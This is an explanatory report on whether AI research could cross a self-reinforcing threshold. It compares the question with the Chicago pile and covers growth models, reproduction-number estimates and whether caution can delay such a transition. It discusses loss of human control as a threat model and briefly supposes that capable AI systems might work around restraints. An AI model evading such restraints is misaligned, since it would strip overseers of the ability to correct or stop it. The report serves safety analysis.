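# Critical thresholds in AI progress, and whether caution can delay or prevent a dangerous transition

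## What a critical threshold in AI progress means

A critical threshold in AI progress is a point beyond which progress would be much faster, or have much larger effects, than earlier years would suggest. The usual candidate is the point at which AI systems become good enough at AI research to drive their own improvement. AI research is largely intellectual work (having ideas, writing programs, making sense of experiments), and AI systems already do some of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) gives examples ranging from a 2016 search for better training algorithms to AI that helps write the code for new AI systems. If better AI makes research faster, and faster research makes better AI, the process could become self-reinforcing. Whether it would, how fast, and whether anyone could hold it back are disputed.

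Much of the worry about a critical threshold is that people could lose control of AI. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that AI is nearing such a threshold but adds that "crossing it is not inevitable". She says crossing it would set off very rapid technological growth, and that if people lost control of AI at that point, they could not regain it. She cites a 2023 survey in which 53% of machine-learning researchers put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 50% or higher, but also mentions experts who think a slow ramp-up is more likely.

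Rapid growth and loss of control can happen separately, though, and neither requires a sharp threshold. A threshold that physicists understand well is a useful starting point.

### A threshold in a pile of uranium

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The average number of new fissions that each fission causes is called *k*. If *k* is 0.99, a chain reaction that starts with a million fissions per round is down to about 43 after a thousand rounds. If *k* is 1.01, it grows to about 21 billion. The physics is the same in both cases, but in the second a slightly larger share of the neutrons hit another uranium atom before they escape or something else absorbs them. This is a threshold effect, a large change in outcome that comes from a small, smooth change in an underlying quantity.

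People first crossed this threshold in Chicago on December 2, 1942, with a pile of graphite and uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi's team had built in a squash court. Cadmium rods absorbed enough neutrons to keep *k* below one. Each time the team drew the last rod out a little further, the neutron count rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 in the afternoon they drew it out another twelve inches, and *k* reached 1.0006. This time the count kept rising, doubling every two minutes until Fermi ended the experiment 28 minutes later, when it had grown about sixteen-thousand-fold. Even so, the Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* puts the pile's output at about half a watt. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the episode to introduce the question of self-improving AI.

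So a system can cross a threshold without any jump in the instrument readings. Crossing it changed the curve's eventual course but had little effect on its level for the first minute or so.

The speed of the growth depends on the generation time, which is the time one round of the feedback takes, as well as on how far *k* is above one. About 0.6% of the neutrons from fission come late, from the decay of fission products, and the Chicago pile needed them to reach a *k* of 1.0006. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which appear at once, *k* was 0.9946. Yudkowsky notes that if prompt neutrons alone had brought *k* to 1.0006, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second because of the shorter generation time, too fast for anyone to stop it with a control rod. In AI, the generation time is the time from an improvement to its use in making the next one.

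The AI counterpart of *k* is the reproduction number, R, which measures how strongly a gain in AI research ability produces further gains, relative to how fast progress gets harder. When R is above 1, gains amplify. Yudkowsky describes three possibilities by analogy with the pile. In an "intelligence fizzle", each improvement contributes less to the next, and the process dies out. In a "combustion", growth speeds up gradually along with the wider economy, and people have some chance to react. In an "explosion", growth is too fast for people to react.

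He also says that he is not arguing by analogy, and the comparison fails in ways that matter a good deal for whether caution can work. Fermi had calculated beforehand that the pile would go critical between its 56th and 57th layers, but nobody has a comparable calculation for AI research. A uranium pile also does nothing to counteract a cadmium rod inserted into it, whereas companies look for ways around obstacles, and capable AI systems might too.

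### Four things that people run together

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI system to repair faults in its software. The system fixes 40% of the faults without help, and that share rises by two percentage points a month.

Suppose that two months later a new version raises the share from 44% to 68% overnight. That is a jump in capability, which means what an AI system can do at a stated reliability and cost. The system has made a year's progress in a day, but the share then goes back to rising two points a month, and engineers still check every repair.

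Or suppose no such version arrives, and the share starts to rise by four points a month instead of two. The rate of growth has changed, but no single month looks odd, and someone who checked only once might miss the change.

In a third version of the story the share keeps to its two points a month throughout. At 50%, however, the system becomes cheaper than the contractor who handles faults at night, and the company cancels the contract. Three hundred people lose their jobs within a week. Capability moved by two points, and the consequences jumped. (If the system disappoints, the company can hire the contractor back.)

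Finally, suppose the system stays at 40% for years. Meanwhile, the engineers who understood the older software retire, the company replaces none of them, and someone deletes their tools. At some point that nobody could identify afterwards, the company loses the ability to run its software without the system, or even to tell whether the repairs are sound. People can no longer correct the outcome, though nothing sudden has happened.

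Researchers have the firmest measure for the jump in capability. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation*, which collected 21 case studies from the history of technology, defines a discontinuity as a jump far above the earlier trend and measures it by the years of ordinary progress it skips. A jump of ten to a hundred years is "moderate", and one of a hundred years or more is "large". For comparison, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes a 2007 leap in computer chess worth a little over five years.

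Measuring a jump in years of previous progress can make a large jump look small when a field moves fast. If an ability has been doubling every four months, a jump that skips one year of progress multiplies it by eight. That jump counts as only one year, far short of even a moderate discontinuity, but it could still leave everyone who has to respond to it badly unprepared. A finding that AI progress contains no large discontinuities would therefore be only mildly reassuring.

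The loss of the ability to correct things is much harder to date. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, an essay on judging the pace of AI, defines the "point of no return" as the day on which people lose most of their ability to reduce AI risk. That might be the day a dangerous system finishes training or goes into use, or it might fall years earlier because less advanced systems had already sent things off course. According to the essay, the loss would probably not happen in one day, since people could lose influence over the future gradually. It could also happen before world economic growth speeds up, so an economic boom may come too late to serve as a warning.

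People's main fear about AI is a transition of this kind, to systems that they can no longer reliably understand, correct or stop. This report calls it a "dangerous transition", however long it takes and whether or not anything changes abruptly along the way.

### From Good's argument to Bostrom's crossover

Turing (1950) compared minds to a nuclear pile. When a neutron enters a pile below critical size, the disturbance it causes dies away. Turing thought most human minds were similar, because an idea put to them yields, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a few minds were supercritical, meaning that they could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked, "Can a machine be made to be supercritical?" and conceded that he had no convincing argument either way.

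I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, imagined teaching a machine how it was built and then asking it to design a larger and more economical one. He expected "an explosive development in science" to follow (Good 1962). He gave a better-known version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under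 control. *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a later essay by the writer Vernor Vinge, reproduces this proviso. Good opened the 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Good's argument is sound but incomplete, because it doesn't address how large each improvement would be. If the first redesign adds one unit of ability, the next half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on, each machine designs a better one forever, but the total gain never reaches two units. An explosion requires the gains to hold up from one round to the next, and Good gives no reason why they should. He also sets the threshold higher than necessary. A machine that beats every human at everything would surely be able to do AI research, but one that was good at AI research and mediocre at most other things might start the feedback much sooner.

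Half a century later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom tried to say where the change would come in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He treats the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). At first, people supply most of the effort. At the "crossover", improvement becomes "mainly driven by the system's own actions", and from then on each gain in intelligence adds to the effort that produces the next.

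The distance to that point matters a great deal. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, uses Google as an example. Suppose the company makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching. The improvement saves them 0.05% of their time, so the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. Google does benefit from its own product, but the effect is so small that it hardly matters. To reach the crossover, a project would have to supply most of what it needs for its own improvement, and the guide expresses doubt that Bostrom showed any AI project would get there quickly.

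Bostrom's crossover compares one system with the rest of the world. A broader notion is more useful now that several companies build advanced AI, each with many systems at work. The cutover point is the point after which AI systems contribute most of the further progress in AI. It is defined by shares, so crossing it need not noticeably change the pace of progress. If people contribute ten units of progress every year while AI's contribution rises by one unit a year from eight to twelve, the total rises steadily from 18 to 22, with no jump when AI's share passes half. The cutover matters because progress after it depends mainly on how much AI's contributions increase its later contributions, and less and less on how many researchers people choose to employ.

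Recursive self-improvement is a looser term. Ord applies it to any use of AI systems to build better ones, whether people still do nearly all the work or none of it. By that definition it has already begun, and its start was not a critical threshold.

"Takeoff" also has more than one meaning. Bostrom meant the period from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, which would be slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. A report on takeoff speeds from the foundation Open Philanthropy concentrates on an earlier period, from AI that is below human level but already has huge effects up to human-level AI. Two people can therefore agree that takeoff will be fast but have different periods in mind. For the feedback in AI research, takeoff is a narrower period than either, in which AI goes from roughly human ability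 at AI research to far beyond it.

### What caution could change

Whether caution can delay or prevent a dangerous transition involves three questions: whether caution can change when a threshold is crossed, how it is crossed, and whether it is crossed at all. The Chicago pile illustrates the difference. Fermi could have postponed the experiment for a month, which would have changed only the date. He could also have left the control rod in place, and the pile would not have crossed the threshold. He instead changed how the crossing happened. His team drew the rod out in small steps and checked the instruments after each, while one man stood by with an axe to cut the rope that held an emergency rod, and others waited on a platform to flood the pile with a cadmium solution.

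Caution might delay the crossing of a critical threshold in AI, make it less abrupt or less dangerous, or prevent it altogether. The restraints that Ord lists have different effects. A limit on how much capability may rise per month makes the crossing less abrupt and, as a side effect, delays it. An enforced pause at a set level of capability delays the crossing, but makes it safer only if someone uses the time well. A ban on certain methods aims to prevent the crossing.

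The answers can also conflict. Ord worries about self-improving AI mainly because capabilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to understand and respond. Bigger steps between releases would also leave no chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A delay that slows safety research as much as everything else doesn't help with that problem. A delay during which unused computing power accumulates might make it worse, because the eventual crossing could be quicker.

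The comparison with the Chicago pile helps least with prevention. One team controlled the pile and all its control rods in December 1942, but companies in more than one country are now building the most capable AI systems. To prevent AI from crossing the threshold, all of them would have to hold back for as long as the danger lasted.

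## The condition under which AI research feeds on itself

Better AI makes AI research faster, but the easiest discoveries tend to come first, and later ones take more work. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is stronger. Economists compare them with an equation that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. It can explain why economic growth stayed roughly constant over the twentieth century even though the number of researchers multiplied.

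### From a growth law to a threshold

For AI, the equation is:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

A is the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work AI systems do with a given amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many copies of an equally good AI system. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

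Whether AI research feeds on itself depends mostly on the two exponents. The first, λ (lambda), is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating work and having to coordinate. With λ = 0.5, four times as many people working at once make only twice as much progress. The second, β (beta), is above 0 and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · L^λ · A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls as A rises. With β = 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the growth rate, so the next doubling takes twice as long. This is normal in technology. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors need ever more research effort to keep growth steady.

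Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power that runs them, C, times the efficiency of their software, so L = C · A. Substituting this into the growth law gives:

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate of A is now δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β). If C stays fixed, this rate rises as A grows when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is smaller. When they are equal, A grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time.

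As the research organisation Forethought explains, a feedback loop produces acceleration only if each doubling takes less time than the one before, even though there is twice as much to double. Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months. If β is 0.4, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last, and the tenth takes less than two months. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 15% longer, and the tenth takes 21 months.

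Taken literally, the equation implies that in the accelerating case, doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into less than four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would really happen. Something would prevent it, such as a physical limit or the time that each round of improvement takes. The equation is useful for the period before then, which could still cover an enormous range of capability.

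The condition λ > β means that λ/β, the returns ratio, is above 1. When research effort grows at a steady rate, this ratio is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. (Some papers call it r, but Ord uses r for the exponent 1+λ−β.) Researchers can estimate the ratio without knowing λ or β separately, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research effort. If efficiency doubles twice a year while effort doubles once, the ratio is 2.

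Full automation of research is neither necessary nor sufficient for progress to accelerate by itself, although people often treat it as the threshold. Suppose, for simplicity, that people and AI systems are interchangeable as researchers, that the number of people stays fixed, and that AI supplies a share s of the total labour. A 1% rise in A then raises total labour by only s times 1%, and the condition becomes s · λ > β, which means AI's share has to exceed one divided by the returns ratio. With a returns ratio of 2, acceleration starts once AI does half the research, which is also the cutover point. With a ratio of 1.25, it starts only at 80%. With a ratio below 1, it never starts, even if AI does all the research.

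Ord adds that an equation for efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but not any growth in intelligence. A company could also use the extra labour to make its AI systems cleverer, and would presumably do whatever worked best. He therefore regards the model as something of a lower bound.

### Burtsev's reproduction number

The growth law assumes that λ and β never change. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a condition that does not need this assumption. He measures AI's research capability by x, the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. His reproduction number is:

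R = χa/σ

The gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in x would raise the productivity of later research if none of the benefit were lost. Some usually is lost, because an AI system may propose a change that fails its tests, waits for a human reviewer or never reaches the next model. The share of the benefit that survives development is χ (chi), which lies between 0 and 1. The rate at which research gets harder as x rises is σ (sigma).

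Suppose a laboratory happens to find a trick that makes its AI 1% better at research than it would otherwise have been. That advantage shrinks over time if R is below 1 and grows if R is above 1.

The growth law is the simplest case of this. Let x be ln A. Then x rises at the growth rate of A, which is δ · C^λ · e^(λx) · e^(−βx) when AI does the research. The first exponential comes from the additional AI labour and the second from the increasing difficulty, so a = λ and σ = β. If nothing gets lost in development, χ = 1 and R is λ/β, the returns ratio.

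Burtsev's own example is more complicated, because χ and σ both change as AI improves. He sets x to 0 today and to 1 at the limit of what the current approach to AI can achieve. He labels 0.5 "AGI", for artificial general intelligence, and 0.8 "ASI", for artificial superintelligence. The surviving share starts at a half and rises towards 1 according to the formula χ = 1/(1 + e^(−10x)), in which the 10 (his k) sets how steeply it rises. Difficulty is σ = 2/(1 − x), which increases without limit as x approaches 1. (Burtsev calls the 2 in this formula β, but it is a different quantity from the β in the growth law.) With a = 3, the reproduction number is:

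R = 3 · χ · (1 − x) / 2

At the start, half the gain survives and R is 0.75. As AI improves, more of the gain survives, and R passes 1 at about x = 0.1 and peaks at 1.06 near x = 0.2. After that, the increasing difficulty outweighs the improvement in χ, and R falls below 1 again at about x = 0.3. By the time AI reaches the level labelled AGI, nearly all of the gain survives, but R is back near 0.75.

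Burtsev calculates how long AI would take to reach his two levels for different values of a. The times below are in years from 2026, and the peak values of R follow from his formula.

| Scenario | a | Highest R | Years to "AGI" | Years to "ASI" | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 | 72.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.35 | 74.13 | 52.79 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.90 | 24.73 | 11.83 |
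| Temporary takeoff | 6 | 2.11 | 8.40 | 11.08 | 2.69 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.29 | 4.50 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Burtsev says no direct estimates exist for the gain, the steepness or the way difficulty increases, and he chose values that would produce different kinds of behaviour. He set the date for AGI without feedback at 2050 because the medians of two expert surveys were roughly there. But the experts presumably allowed for some feedback, so the scenarios with feedback probably put AGI too early.

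The dates are less informative than the pattern, which is that feedback compounds and so shortens the time to reach the higher level much more than the time to reach the lower one. Even in the "smooth scaling" scenario, where R never exceeds 0.18, ASI arrives about 22 years sooner than it would without feedback.

Crossing R = 1 makes little difference by itself. If a were 2.8 instead of 3, R would peak just below 1. Under Burtsev's equation, without the half-year feedback delay he includes, AGI would arrive only about six months later and ASI about two years later. A chain reaction at 1.01 grows far larger than one at 0.99, but only after each has stayed on its side of the threshold for many rounds. In Burtsev's example, R exceeds 1 too briefly and by too little for that to happen.

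R might not stay below 1 afterwards, however. The limit at x = 1 applies to one approach to AI, and a new architecture or training method could raise it. If a breakthrough raised the limit from 1 to 1.5 just as AI reached the AGI level, R in the example would jump from 0.75 to about 1.5. Progress could then come in several bursts, each ending when the latest approach ran out of easy improvements.

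### Why intelligence and speed are poor guides to the threshold

In the example, R is about the same today as it is at AGI, and it is highest somewhere in between. In this model, the threshold at which AI research starts to feed on itself is therefore a property of the whole research process, including the people in it, rather than a level of intelligence. Two companies could use the same AI model and have different values of R, because one adopts most of the model's good ideas while the other lacks the staff or computing power to test them. Burtsev points out that χ can be high even when people do a lot of the work, if they evaluate and adopt AI's contributions efficiently. It can also be low in a highly autonomous system whose results keep failing their tests.

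Speed is no better a guide to the threshold. In the growth law, δ and C affect how fast A grows, but the threshold depends only on λ and β. A company that doubles its research computing power finds improvements faster and also uses up the easy ones faster. If a company doubles its human research staff every six months and its returns ratio is 0.5, its software becomes twice as efficient every year even if AI contributes nothing to the research.

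Progress can also look ordinary when it is above the threshold. Suppose λ is 0.525 and β is 0.5, so R is 1.05, and efficiency currently doubles every six months. After ten doublings, which take more than four and a half years, the doubling time has fallen to five months. Measurements of AI capabilities are rough, so that change would be easy to miss or to attribute to a larger budget.

A graph of rising AI capabilities therefore cannot show whether R is above 1. Burtsev would instead measure how much each gain in AI's research ability adds to later productivity, and how quickly the research gets harder. In this model, restraint in the form of lower research spending slows progress but does not change R.

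### Laboratories that cross the threshold together

AI laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's staff, share software and sometimes use the same AI models, so an improvement at one laboratory can speed up research at another.

Two laboratories might each have an R of 0.7 when working alone. A 1% gain at either one then leads to a 0.7% gain in the next round, then 0.49%, and after ten rounds almost nothing is left. If each gain also produces a gain 0.4 times as large at the other laboratory, the original 1% leads to 0.7% in one place and 0.4% in the other, or 1.1% in total. After ten rounds the combined gain is about 2.6%, so the pair is above the threshold even though each laboratory alone is well below it.

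For any number of laboratories, Burtsev puts these values in a matrix, with each laboratory's own R on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other entries. The R of the whole group is the matrix's spectral radius, the factor by which a gain eventually grows each round as it circulates among the laboratories.

He also simulates three hypothetical industries. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts with an R of exactly 1. The second is an open ecosystem in which every laboratory has an R below 1, but they share a lot and put in 20% less research effort. The third has rival blocs that put in 20% more effort than the closed laboratories and pass on improvements slowly. AGI arrives soonest in the industry with rival blocs, after 9.0 years, compared with 9.8 in the open ecosystem and 10.4 with closed laboratories. The interval from AGI to ASI is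 shortest in the open ecosystem, at 2.8 years, compared with 4.5 for the rival blocs and 6.1 for the closed laboratories.

The numbers don't establish that openness is dangerous, because Burtsev chose them to illustrate different mechanisms, and effort, delay and sharing all vary at once. The mathematics gives firmer support to the point that a company could correctly measure its own R as below 1 and still be part of an industry that had crossed the threshold.

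### Estimates of the returns ratio

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson try to estimate the returns ratio. In their scenario, AI has fully automated AI research and the amount of computer hardware then stays fixed. A returns ratio above 1 would then be enough for software progress to accelerate.

Eth and Davidson compare how fast software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. For large language models, they cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with an uncertainty range of five to fourteen months. The cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021, partly because of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of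 about six months for software efficiency.

The resulting estimates of the returns ratio vary a good deal by field. The estimate is about 1.4 for computer vision, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4, and about 0.8 for computer chess. For algorithms in general it is 4, which is a median improvement of 28% a year divided by the roughly 7% a year at which American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew. The researchers say readers should take this last figure with "an especially large grain of salt".

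They then adjust these figures upwards. Better training methods multiply the benefits of other improvements, such as ways to make a model run faster, and this might double the ratio. New abilities, which efficiency figures largely miss, might double it again. This raises their best guess to about 1 to 4. Finally, they reduce it to about 0.5 to 2, because the historical improvements all came while researchers' computing power was growing every year, and in their scenario that growth stops.

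The final range rests more on judgement than on measurement. In proportional terms it is centred exactly on the threshold of 1, so it doesn't show which side AI research is on. Eth and Davidson still consider accelerating software progress "at least decently likely" in their scenario, but they say nobody can be confident either way. That seems a fair reading of the evidence, if perhaps slightly generous.

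The adjustment for hardware is the weakest part. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the estimates may be due to extra chips. Growing hardware also let researchers look for good algorithms at scales nobody had explored, and these easy discoveries would run out if hardware stopped growing. On the other hand, more efficient software reduces the computing each experiment needs, and researchers can learn a lot about large systems from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power.

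Data from AI companies have not resolved whether additional research labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated this using figures from four AI laboratories for 2014 to 2024, and two ways of setting up the estimate gave opposite answers. If labour cannot make up for the shortage, a huge number of AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve much less than the historical returns ratio implies.

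R is also unlikely to stay constant. Eth and Davidson expect it to fall eventually to zero, when software reaches the physical limits of the hardware. They see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability, and they think an explosion is more likely if AI automates research early, while many improvements are still within reach. This implies that a delay could lower R somewhat if human researchers used up the easier software improvements first. But those improvements would also make AI more capable before the feedback began, which makes this an awkward way to improve safety.

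### A rough calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, reach a closely related condition by another route. They ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or training compute. In the version that they try to measure, this happens when the product of three numbers is above 1:

- the return to research, which corresponds to the returns ratio
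- how much research effort increases when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software becomes more efficient

With x = ln A, the product equals Burtsev's R. In the growth law with only AI labour, the second and third numbers together equal 1, because doubling efficiency doubles the labour. Cunningham and colleagues allow other values, to account for research that also needs people and experiments.

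The first number is based on estimates that software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, which gives a return of 1. The third is based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability from the research group Epoch AI. An efficiency gain of roughly 15% adds one point to the index, so the feedback continues only if that point raises research productivity by roughly 15%.

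The second number is the hardest to find. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold increase is about 9% per point, which is well short of 15% and corresponds to an R of about 0.56.

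Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, which would make R even lower. But 9% is an average over more than a year, and they believe recent points have been worth more than earlier ones. R could therefore be higher now than the average suggests, and it is probably rising.

The conclusion also depends heavily on the return to research. If the return were 2, at the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware, the required gain in research productivity per point on the index would be less than 8%, so a gain of 9% would cross the threshold. A return that high is plausible. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list has software efficiency improving tenfold a year, and dividing that growth rate by theirs for research effort gives a return of about 2.1. If the return were 0.5, at the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, the required gain would be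 about 31% and the threshold would be far off. The calculation is good evidence that R was not far above 1 over this period, but weak evidence about how close it was to 1. In a note for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists call the calibration "very loose" and say that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if R passed 1, the acceleration might be short-lived or confined to a few fields. Suppose that training an AI system involves two necessary steps that use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress on that step could be explosive, but once the step needed almost no computing power, training as a whole would still need about half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they consider spurts likely because AI helps more with some parts of the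 work than with others. The feedback also requires only that AI be good at improving algorithms, so progress might be fast in software and mathematics, where a computer can check the results, and remain slow in messier kinds of work.

AI progress can also accelerate when software research alone falls short of the threshold. More capable AI earns money that pays for more chips and data, and it can speed up chip research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine this feedback through the economy with feedback within research, and find that growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns. The mathematics is much like that for several laboratories, with sectors of the economy in their place. In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5% of the work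 in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic feedback out of their calculation, partly because they expect it to be slower.

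## Delays and bottlenecks that limit the speed of the feedback

If R rose just above 1, runaway growth in AI research would still take time, because each improvement has to go through design, experiments, training and release before it can help produce the next one. Ord argues that recent models of AI research neglect this delay, and that the most extreme kind of growth looks much harder to achieve once a model includes it. Research also needs resources that a surge of AI researchers would not provide by itself, such as computing power for experiments.

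### Growth that comes in rounds

Equations like the growth law treat feedback as instantaneous. If A starts at 1 and rises at a rate of A² per year, it reaches infinity after exactly one year, because every tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. If the gains instead arrive only once a year, so that A rises by A² at the end of each year, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five years. It grows very fast but never becomes infinite. The same holds for any other growth rule, as long as the gains arrive at fixed intervals.

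Ord therefore models feedback as a series of rounds whose length can change. He writes T_n for the generation time of the nth round and ΔA_n for the amount that A gains in it. He proves that A has a vertical asymptote, meaning that it goes to infinity by a finite date, if and only if:

Σ T_n < ∞ and Σ ΔA_n = ∞

The rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and the total gain must grow without limit. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on shorten quickly enough, because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on shorten too slowly, because their total length has no limit.

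Easily meeting one condition does not make up for failing the other. In one of Ord's examples, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. If A starts at 1, A has 620 digits after little more than two years, yet it never reaches infinity. In another, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. A does reach infinity, but only after about 101 years, and it gains only about 10 in the first ten years. So whether growth has an asymptote is a poor guide to how dangerous it would be.

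The theorem also draws attention to growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite. With instantaneous feedback, such growth is rare:

| Rate at which A rises | Growth of A over time | Infinite by a finite date? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | linear | no |
| √A | quadratic | no |
| A | exponential | no |
| A log A | double exponential | no |
| A² | hyperbolic | yes |

In a smooth equation, only rules very close to A log A make A grow faster than exponentially while staying finite at every date. If rounds cannot become arbitrarily short, however, this is the normal result whenever gains rise more than in proportion to A. Ord imagines an AI measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the usual models, this growth would be approaching an asymptote, but if the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

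He does not find this very reassuring. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, every year would still bring a decade of ordinary progress.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple intelligence explosion in 1985. In Ord's version, computing speed doubles every two years, and AI systems then take over the work of improving computers. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers now run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes half a year, and so on:

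2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4

After four years, computing speed is infinite. Each round only doubles it, and the asymptote comes entirely from the shrinking generation time.

Now suppose no round can take less than three months, because somebody has to build and test the new machines. The rounds take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. After four years computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and after five years 512 times. From then on they become 16 times as fast every year. If the minimum is one month instead, they are 64 times as fast after four years and about 260,000 times as fast after five.

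Any minimum time between generations of AI models prevents the predicted growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, but people have a realistic chance of keeping up only if that minimum is long enough. A compulsory waiting period between models would lengthen it.

Ord thinks there is very likely a limit to how short each round of AI improvement can get. Some rounds take decades, such as inventing a new way to print chips, and others take months, such as improving the main training run of a model. An AI system can revise its own scaffold (the software that lets it use tools and organise its work) in seconds, but he expects those gains to run out quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore describes a plausible explosion in which growth would speed up as AI replaced slow human work, settle into a much faster exponential when the rounds could not get any shorter, and finally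 level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities.

### How quickly a gain can multiply

Burtsev derives a related limit for the period when R is above 1. A small gain in research ability grows by at most a factor of R each time it goes round the loop, and each trip takes at least the feedback delay, τ (tau). However much research a company does, the gain therefore cannot grow faster than:

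ln(R)/τ

With an R of 1.5 and a delay of half a year, the limit is about 0.81 per year, so a gain takes at least ten months to double. More research brings the doubling time closer to this minimum but never below it. If research moves at a pace that would cut its own productivity by 63% a year without feedback, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of 2.4 years. At ten times that pace, the doubling time is about 12 months. Another tenfold increase would shorten it by less than two months, whereas halving the delay would halve the minimum to five months.

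The limit applies to the growth of an extra gain. AI capability as a whole can rise faster for other reasons, such as bigger budgets. The limit also becomes much less restrictive as R increases. In Burtsev's "rapid transition" scenario, where R peaks at 5.29, the minimum doubling time at the peak is two and a half months.

Nuclear reactors depend on a delay of this kind. Prompt neutrons can complete a round of fission in about a ten-thousandth of a second. The 0.6% of neutrons that are delayed appear about 13 seconds later on average, which raises the average generation time to about 0.08 seconds. At the Chicago pile's *k* of 1.0006, the neutron count doubles in about 1,150 rounds, or about a minute and a half, which is close to what Fermi's team observed. Operators can therefore hold a reactor at a *k* of 1, or slightly above it when they want more power, and still have time to move the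 control rods.

This works only while the reaction depends on the delayed neutrons. If *k* rises above about 1.006, the prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction alone, and the delayed neutrons no longer limit how fast it grows.

AI research might have a similar second threshold, because it also combines fast and slow feedback. Suppose the total R is 1.2, with 0.9 from improvements that take a day to feed back, such as better scaffolds, and 0.3 from new models that take half a year. A gain then doubles about every four months, because the fast feedback alone would die out. If the split is instead 1.1 and 0.1, the total is the same, but a gain doubles in about a week.

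AI feedback differs from a nuclear chain reaction in how well people understand the delays and whether they can shorten them. Physicists have precisely measured what share of neutrons is delayed and for how long, and nobody can make fission products decay faster. How AI feedback divides between fast and slow routes has not been measured, and AI companies have strong commercial reasons to shorten the slow ones. An AI developer that deliberately operated near an R of 1 would therefore not know how large its safety margin was.

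### Harder ideas and too many researchers

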